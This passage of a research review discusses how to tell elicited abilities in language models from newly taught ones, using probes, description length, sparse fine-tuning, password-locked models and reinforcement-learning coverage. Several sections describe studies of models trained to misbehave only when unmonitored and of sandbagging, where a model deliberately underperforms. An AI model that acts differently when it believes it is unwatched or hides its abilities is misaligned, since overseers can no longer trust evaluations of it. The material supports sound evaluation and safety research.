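The objection is less serious for Burns and colleagues' six-point gain than for a single probe score, because both of their probes learned from true labels. Fine-tuning might still have made the activations easier to classify in general, rather than making the truth in particular easier to read. A control task could test this by giving each topic a random yes or no label and training probes to predict it. The labels have to depend on something that recurs, such as the topic, because if each question had its own random label, any probe would score about 50% on new questions. If fine-tuning left accuracy on the topic labels unchanged, it had made the truth in particular easier to read,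 but if that accuracy also rose by six points, the original gain would be weak evidence of this.

Even then, a control task could not show whether the student already had the knowledge before training. A student that made hidden knowledge linearly decodable and a student that learned a new feature from the weak labels could have the same selectivity. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know in advance what the base model could do.

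## Tests tried on models whose abilities are known

Researchers can check a test by applying it to a model whose abilities they know, usually because they taught it a skill or hid one. The test fails if it indicates elicitation when the model learned something new, or new learning when the model already had the ability. These experiments have mostly examined how quickly a model learns, how few of its parameters need to change, and whether different methods can recover a hidden ability.

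### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues measure the speed of learning in bits. A model that gives the correct label a probability *p* needs −log₂ *p* bits to encode it. A label the model confidently expects costs almost nothing, while a yes-or-no label it can only guess costs one bit. Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits needed to encode the training labels with the model as it learns, minus the number needed with the final model. For *n* labels,

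EDL = (sum of each label's cost just before the model trains on it) − *n* × (final model's average cost on new examples)

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels and the final model needs 0.05 bits for each. If the model pays 1 bit for each of the first 5 labels and 0.05 bits for each of the rest, then

EDL = 5 × 1 + 995 × 0.05 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 4.75 bits

If it pays 1 bit for each of the first 400 labels, then

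EDL = 400 × 1 + 600 × 0.05 − 1,000 × 0.05 = 380 bits

The two runs start and finish at the same level, but the first looks like elicitation and the second like new learning. On a plot of the loss in bits on each label against the number of labels seen, EDL is the area between the learning curve and its final level. Here that area is a rectangle 0.95 bits high, 5 labels wide for the first run and 400 for the second.

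EDL counts the bits needed to encode each label only the first time the model sees it, and it measures the final number of bits per label on new examples, so memorizing the training set does not increase EDL. But EDL depends on the training settings. If a lower learning rate made the model take 50 labels instead of 5 to reach its final level, EDL would rise from 4.75 to 47.5 bits, although the model knew just as much at the start. Comparisons therefore require the same settings in every run. The analysis also covers only supervised fine-tuning, so researchers can't yet use it to settle the dispute over RLVR.

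### Cases where the simple reading fails

Donoway and colleagues use several simplified models of learning to explain what EDL measures. If the labels are random, each one takes as many bits to encode at the end of training as at the start, so EDL is zero however long training lasts. EDL is also near zero if the model could already do the task well. A small EDL therefore suggests elicitation only when performance improved a lot.

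In another case, a single example can have a large effect. Suppose a model is choosing among 1,024 rules, and only one of them predicts "yes" for a particular question. The model gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so if the label is "yes", its log loss is 10 bits and it identifies the right rule. Such labels are rare. The paper suggests that a yes-or-no label can carry more information about the rule than its own entropy, but on average it can't carry more than one bit.

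On the elicitation account, pretraining has left only a few candidate rules, and an example or two picks out the right one. But a model can also learn something new from very little information. If an invented word has four equally likely meanings, learning the right one takes two bits, even though the model couldn't have known it beforehand. A small EDL means the model had little left to learn, which doesn't establish that it already had the ability.

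New learning can also be hard to see if it matters only for rare inputs. A new skill that saves Δ bits on a share π of test questions improves the average by π × Δ bits. If it saves one bit on each of 1% of the questions, the average improves by only 0.01 bits.

For a task made up of many separate facts, the size of the dataset matters. Suppose there are *K* facts, the model has to see each one once, and knowing a fact saves Δ bits. The expected EDL per example is approximately

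EDL/*n* = (*K*Δ/*n*) · [1 − (1 + *n*/*K*) · e^(−*n*/*K*)]

This rises until *n* is about 1.79*K* and then falls. With 100 facts, the peak comes at about 179 examples, when the model has seen about 83% of the facts. Donoway and colleagues take an early rise as a sign of new learning, whereas under elicitation they expect EDL per example to fall as the dataset grows. But if a researcher's smallest dataset had 500 examples, the researcher would see only the fall, and learning 100 new facts would look like elicitation.

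Answer format can cause the same mistake. A model usually learns the format quickly, so EDL per example may fall at first and rise only later, when the model starts to learn the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand.

### EDL in trained language models

*Bits That Count*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, measures EDL in language models of several families and sizes, on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough for it to reach a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

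Controlled experiments provide the best evidence that prior knowledge causes this difference. Donoway and colleagues preview experiments from a companion paper in which models learned a skill, such as multiplication written with operators, before training on the target task. Learning the skill first reduced the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and EDL followed the pattern expected for elicitation rather than new learning. When the researchers shuffled the labels, EDL fell to nearly zero.

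The target task stayed the same and only the model's preparation changed, so differences between tasks can't explain the result. But the experiment compares models that had recently learned a relevant skill with models that lacked it. In most disputed cases, the base model is somewhere in between. It succeeds very rarely, or it can perform the steps but not combine them. The preview gives no figure for how much information training would require in those cases, so it provides no cutoff for classifying them.

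### Training only a few parameters

If a model already has an ability, training very few parameters may be enough to bring it out. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The share of the gap recovered roughly followed an S-shaped logistic curve as the number of trained parameters increased.

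As with the 13-number update to a reasoning model, so few parameters can't store many new facts, but changing them might connect existing parts of the model in a new way. The paper describes its results only as a potential way to tell elicitation from teaching.

The number of parameters a run needs may also be a less sensitive measure than EDL. According to Donoway and colleagues, performance suffers in elicitation when EDL exceeds about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable parameter, while the limit in teaching is above 1 bit. At those rates, the run with an EDL of 4.75 bits would need about 50 to 500 parameters, and the run with 380 bits would need fewer than 380. The two runs could therefore need similar numbers of parameters even though their EDLs differ by a factor of 80.

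Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They looked for hidden behaviors, which all the models could produce but only some tended to, rather than hidden abilities. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review the responses. For example, one version stopped pointing out flaws in a user's reasoning. Each version had a matched control that always behaved well. Ten kinds of prompting attack couldn't distinguish the five models from their controls.

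The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 plain examples of the relevant behavior, updating a randomly chosen share of the trainable parameters. When they updated 5%, all five models with a hidden behavior learned it faster than their controls. When they updated too few parameters, neither the model nor its control learned the behavior, and when they updated too many, both did. The gap between them was widest at 3–10% for most behaviors, but at 10–50% for laziness (leaving a task unfinished). Someone testing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which share to use, so they would have to try several.

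Kane and colleagues also tried the method without control models, training each of the five models on all five behaviors. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behavior but not the other behaviors. The lazy model struggled to learn laziness, as did the other four, so at this setting the test missed a behavior the researchers knew was there.

A test on Google's Gemma 3 shows why slow learning doesn't prove that an ability is missing. The model has a known tendency to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of its parameters was enough to bring this out. Getting it to answer English questions in Greek required training at least 25%. Gemma can presumably already write Greek, so it lacked only the tendency to use it when answering English questions.

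Kane and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments don't establish how often the method is wrong. With five successes out of five, the true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The method also distinguished seven models, built by another team, from the starting model they shared, but the researchers had selected models that showed their hidden behavior clearly.

### Abilities locked behind a password

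To hide abilities they knew a model had, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. Without the password, the model looks weak, but the researchers know it has the ability, so they can tell when a method fails to find it.

Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, added a harder-to-undo lock based on a method called circuit breaking. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), this trains both the model's answers and its internal representations to differ when the password is absent. The table combines the two studies' results.

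| Method, without the password | Where it recovered the ability | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Programming and mathematics, often with one example; multiple-choice questions, with a few hundred | Explaining bugs in code |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers | Partly, to above the weaker model's own level | Often far below the level with the password |
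| Reinforcement learning | Programming and explaining bugs | Mathematics, when the locked model imitated a very weak one |
| Prompting | Multiple-choice questions, with either lock | Programming, with the circuit-breaking lock |
| Steering | Little or no success | Multiple-choice questions, with either lock |

The problem with bug explanations seems to have been the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues used reference explanations that the locked model had trouble imitating, and adding more didn't help. When they used explanations from the strong model they had built the locked model to imitate, it performed almost as well as it did with the password. A researcher who had only the reference explanations would have underestimated the locked model.

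In one version of reinforcement learning, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on the best 64 solutions and repeated this for 50 rounds. Reinforcement learning failed for a different reason: the locked model in the mathematics test was imitating Pythia-1B, which is very bad at such problems, so it produced few correct solutions to reinforce. When the researchers had it imitate random tokens instead, reinforcement learning couldn't find any good answers.

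These models had the ability even when reinforcement learning made no progress. Stalled training and a score of zero, like the one on the Manufactoria puzzles, are therefore weak evidence that a base model lacks a skill. A model that imitates random tokens would also fail a coverage test, however well it performed when given the password.

The failure of steering on multiple-choice questions affects how to interpret tests of internal features. Ward and colleagues could not make a base model backtrack by steering it, but if steering can fail on an ability the model definitely has, their result is weak evidence about whether the base model could backtrack. The online summary of *The Elicitation Game* ranks fine-tuning as the best method and reports that prompting with examples and writing the start of the model's response for it worked reasonably well.

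Locked models also make it harder to treat transfer as evidence of new learning. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on demonstrations from one subject, its hidden performance often returned in other subjects too, even when each subject had its own password. They locked one model on both programming and mathematics, and training on one helped unlock the other. Someone who didn't know about the lock might think the model had learned a general skill from a narrow set of examples.

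These experiments are mainly useful for finding cases where a test misses an ability the model has. Every locked model had the ability, so the experiments can't measure how often a test would report elicitation in a model that had to learn the skill. Measuring that would require matched models without the ability, like the controls that Kane and colleagues used for hidden behaviors.

### Differences from ordinary latent abilities

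A password lock hides an ability that is complete and recently practiced. Greenblatt and colleagues usually trained the strong model to do the task better before they trained the locked model to give the strong model's answers whenever it saw the password. They warn that good answers may be less prominent in ordinary models, so eliciting them could take many more examples. They consider their results more informative about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, than about abilities that stay hidden for ordinary reasons.

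The artificial locks can also be fragile. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned some locked models on a few answers from the weak model they were already imitating. This should have taught them nothing useful, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect was too small to explain the gains from good demonstrations, but it suggests that almost any further training can partly unlock a model.

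To find out whether password locks added after pretraining are unusually easy to undo, the researchers trained small models with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions. Some models learned all the functions first and were then fine-tuned to hide half of them. Others had the password rule in their training data from the start. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same performance, though the total was still small. The number of demonstrations needed therefore depends partly on how a model came to hide its ability, even when the ability is the same.

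Reinforcement learning may work better on locked models than on ordinary ones. The weak model in these experiments had trained on the strong model's answers, so a locked model without the password still made recognizable attempts at the task. A base model with an ordinary latent ability might never try the right approach.

Locked models also provide little evidence about partial abilities. A locked model can do the whole task once the password appears, whereas Llama-3.1-8B could apply single string functions but only occasionally combine them. The string-function experiments are closer to the disputed cases in this respect, because the researchers taught the model the single functions and knew which ones it had practiced.

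*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also cautions that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that sandbag because of goals that emerged during training or reasoning in the prompt. It tested ten models with one team of auditors and concluded that this sample was too small to estimate how often its methods would detect a hidden ability.

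## Why researchers give the tests different weight

Experiments on locked models show which tests miss an ability, but not how much a miss matters. A company planning its next training run can tolerate mistakes that a team checking for dangerous abilities can't, so they have reason to trust different tests even if they agree about the evidence.

### Whether reinforcement learning can keep improving models

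Yue and colleagues began by comparing RLVR to reinforcement learning for Go and Atari, where systems kept improving with no obvious ceiling. Many researchers expected RLVR to do the same for language models. If it did, trained models should solve problems their base models can't. To test this, the team had to estimate everything a base model could solve. They rejected majority voting and best-of-N, in which a verifier picks one of N answers, because both can discard a correct answer. They also stress that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

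The researchers suggest that the ceiling exists because RLVR relies on pretraining to steer the model toward sensible responses. A language model can write so many different responses that a random search would almost never earn a reward. Responses unlike those favored by pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn nothing, so training tends to reinforce what the base model already does. The researchers therefore recommend better exploration and tasks in which the model acts, sees the result and tries again.

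Coverage matters less to someone who only wants correct answers. On one set of hard graph-coloring puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that ProRL solved 96% on a single attempt and its starting model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. RLVR made the model far more useful to anyone who can't check 2,048 answers, even though it didn't widen the range of puzzles the model could solve.

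*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a rule for interpreting coverage. If single-attempt accuracy rises while coverage at a large *k* stays close to the base model's or falls below it, training has mainly reallocated probability. If previously unsolved problems become solvable at the same *k*, training has moved the boundary of what the model can solve. Both conditions can hold at once, as in the June 2026 study of overtraining, where the model became able to solve 38 problems and lost the ability to solve 152 others. Someone forecasting total coverage would give more weight to the net loss, while someone asking whether RLVR ever adds anything would examine the gains.

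### Sound reasoning and discovery

Wen and colleagues reject scores based only on answers because they want to know whether RLVR improves reasoning. Benchmarks have known answers, but on an open problem the reasoning may be the only evidence that an answer is correct. That is a good reason to prefer CoT-pass@k, provided the judge is reliable. Yue and colleagues also wanted to exclude lucky guesses, but thought checking a sample by hand was enough.

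Sun and colleagues were looking for cases where training taught a model new skills, so they needed puzzles that the base model never solved and a test of transfer. One sound example is enough to show that this can happen, even in the invented language of the Manufactoria puzzles. But we can't learn much from one example about how often ordinary training on mathematics has the same effect, which is closer to what Yue and colleagues studied. Yue's team limits its conclusion to current methods, so both teams could be right.

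### How easily someone could bring out a dangerous ability

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, published guidelines for eliciting a model's abilities (METR, 2024). The aim is to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, since someone might steal the model and fine-tune it, and users will try prompts and tools that the evaluators did not. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the evaluators' particular tasks.

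METR sorts failures by how easy they are to fix. A failure is "spurious" if a bug fix, a small amount of training data or a little work on the model's tools would remove it, and the same fix would work for almost any task. Examples include refusing on ethical grounds and submitting an answer without checking it. A failure is "real" if it has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons incorrectly about a difficult technical concept. A failure is a "tradeoff" if the fix would help on some tasks but might cause problems on others.

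Evaluators first try to fix all three kinds of failure on practice tasks. On the final test, they can still repair a spurious failure or count the run as a success, but they have to leave real failures as they are.

These categories don't match the distinction between elicitation and new learning. METR treats a failure as spurious if the model lacks a few generally useful facts that a standard prompt could supply, such as the current date or how its tools work. Supplying them gives the model knowledge it lacked, but takes so little effort that an attacker could easily do the same. If a model has a hidden ability that takes great effort to bring out, its failure to show that ability could count as real.

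Donoway and colleagues also focus on what fine-tuning requires, asking how much it can achieve with a small amount of information. For this question, the amount of training needed matters more than whether the base model ever succeeds without it.

Coverage is still relevant when attackers can easily check results. An attacker can run a program meant to break into a computer and see whether it works, so a success rate of 1% may be enough. If each failure is expensive or attracts attention, the success rate on a single attempt matters more.

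METR describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". When it published them, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed that the three types of failure behave as expected. It suggests testing the procedure on a password-locked model but doesn't require this.

### Supervising models that know more than their supervisors

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak supervisors could bring out knowledge that a stronger model already had. The stronger model can average out random errors in the supervisor's labels, but where the supervisor is consistently wrong, the model has to rely on what it already knows.

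Coverage is of limited use here because someone has to recognize the one correct answer among hundreds of attempts. Five-example prompts are better evidence of existing knowledge, particularly when they work despite flawed labels. A linear probe can also help, but it usually needs true labels, which supervisors may not have for the questions that matter most. Researchers therefore have to test the idea on questions people can answer and hope the results apply to harder ones.

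### The cost of each error

| Decision | Mistaking a taught skill for an elicited one | Mistaking an elicited skill for a taught one |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to invest in more RLVR | Developers abandon a method that could go further | Developers pay for more training that soon stalls |
| Whether a model is safe to release | Evaluators expect the skill to be easier to bring out in similar models than it is | Evaluators overlook how cheaply outsiders could bring it out |
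| Whether weak supervision will work | Developers rely on it for tasks where the model has nothing to elicit | Developers give up on supervision that would have worked |

The error in the last column is usually worse for decisions about release. Hofstätter and colleagues note that people have brought out latent abilities in many cases, sometimes long after a model's release. To guard against this error, METR's guidelines advise evaluators not to use their discretion over excluding or repeating runs to lower a model's score. METR also suggests adding a safety margin, since the developer may improve the model before its next evaluation or outsiders may improve a stolen copy.

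Too much caution is also a problem. METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they incorrectly treat some failures as spurious. METR says its example protocol is meant to avoid being overly conservative.

The relative costs determine how much evidence a decision requires. Suppose that missing a latent dangerous ability costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the ability is latent, taking precautions has the lower expected cost when

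50*p* > 1 − *p*

which means when *p* is above about 2%. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%. Two people who both put the probability at 10% could therefore reach opposite decisions without disagreeing about the evidence.

Which interpretation is more cautious depends on what a researcher is worried about. Someone worried about dangerous abilities should be slow to conclude that a model lacks one, while someone relying on weak supervision should hesitate to assume that the model already has the knowledge it needs.

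### The argument from scale

Most published comparisons of coverage use open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Critics often object that the largest laboratories train much bigger models and use far more computing power for reinforcement learning, so their results may differ. Model size and the amount of training are separate factors, and either could change the results without the other.

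The counts from Wu and colleagues provide some evidence of how large the gains and losses are. For each trained model, the table shows the percentage of questions it gained out of those its starting model never solved, and the percentage it lost out of those its starting model solved.

| Trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 4.3% | 6.4% |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 4.4% | 2.0% |
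| Skywork-OR1-7B | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 3.5% | 0.9% |

The larger models lost fewer of the problems they could already solve, but they didn't gain more of the ones they couldn't. This is evidence against the idea that size alone makes RLVR better at adding abilities, but it is weak because the models also differed in their training, the 14-billion-parameter models were tested on fewer questions outside mathematics, and the questions a stronger model can't solve are probably harder.

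The effect of more training seems to depend on how researchers use the extra computing power. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, coverage fell as training steps increased. When they raised the training attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, even though they could run only 220 steps. The base model still overtook the trained one, and the researchers left open whether larger-scale training would change that.

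Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (March 2026) provides some evidence from a much larger model. Cursor makes a programming tool, and Composer 2 is its model for multi-step software tasks. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32 billion of them for each token. During reinforcement learning, average performance and best-of-K performance (the best result among K attempts) both rose on held-out tasks and on the company's own benchmark. Cursor concludes that training improved coverage and did not merely reweight a fixed set of solutions.

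Cursor's report doesn't state K, which makes its result hard to compare with earlier ones. If K was 8 or 16, the result doesn't conflict with Yue and colleagues' results, in which base models caught up only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

Cursor also started reinforcement learning from an unusual model. It had taken an existing model, Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and fine-tuned it on programming tasks. In a smaller experiment with a 30-billion-parameter model, versions that predicted code better after this preparation earned higher rewards after the same number of reinforcement learning steps. What a model learns beforehand seems to affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning, which is consistent with elicitation but doesn't rule out new learning.

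Cursor's result may have causes other than scale. The company never trained on the same prompt twice, whereas the model in the overtraining study went through its problems 20 times. Composer 2 also uses tools and receives the results of its actions, much as Yue and colleagues recommended. To find out whether size mattered, researchers would have to train small and large models the same way and compare them at the same stated *k*.

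As of October 2026, no frontier laboratory seems to have published such a comparison of its own base and trained models. Outsiders usually can't make one, because developers of closed models generally offer access only to the finished model. Comparing two successive releases is a poor substitute, since the newer one may have had different pretraining as well as more reinforcement learning. Researchers need even more access to use probes, which require the model's activations, or EDL, which requires its predictions during training.

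Even with open models, the "base" in a comparison may already have had further training after pretraining. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from R1's reasoning, as did the 14-billion-parameter programming model that Yue and colleagues tested. These comparisons can isolate the effect of later reinforcement learning, but the starting model's coverage includes what it learned from R1.

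A laboratory could provide useful evidence without releasing a model. For each of a set of new problems, it could publish how many times the model answered correctly before and after reinforcement learning, along with the number of attempts and the sampling settings. Outsiders could then count separately the problems the model started solving and those it stopped solving, and estimate how many of these changes were due to chance, though they would have to trust the laboratory's figures.

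### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some of these disputes are about facts, such as whether Composer 2 has better coverage than its starting model at 1,024 attempts, or whether the judge wrongly rejected sound solutions by Qwen2.5-32B. More samples or expert graders could settle such questions, even if researchers define a new ability differently.

Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the measurements. Since almost no response has a probability of exactly zero, Wu and colleagues call a question accessible only if the model's chance of solving it is above a chosen threshold ε. Training can raise that chance above one threshold but not another, and no experiment can determine which threshold should define "new".

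Researchers can also disagree about whether combining old skills counts as learning a new one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) argues that RLVR creates new abilities by making a model better at small tasks it can already solve, which lets it build complex lines of reasoning absent from the base model. Another researcher could accept this mechanism but call the result elicitation, because the model could already do every small task. The two sides would disagree about facts only if they expected different results, such as whether a few worked examples would be enough for the base model to combine the tasks.

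The choice of word can still change people's predictions. Calling an ability "elicited" suggests that bringing it out again would take little training, while "taught" suggests it would take a lot. Neither prediction follows from the definitions, since training can fail to recover a hidden ability and a model can learn something new from very little data. Anyone who needs to know how much training is required has to measure it separately.
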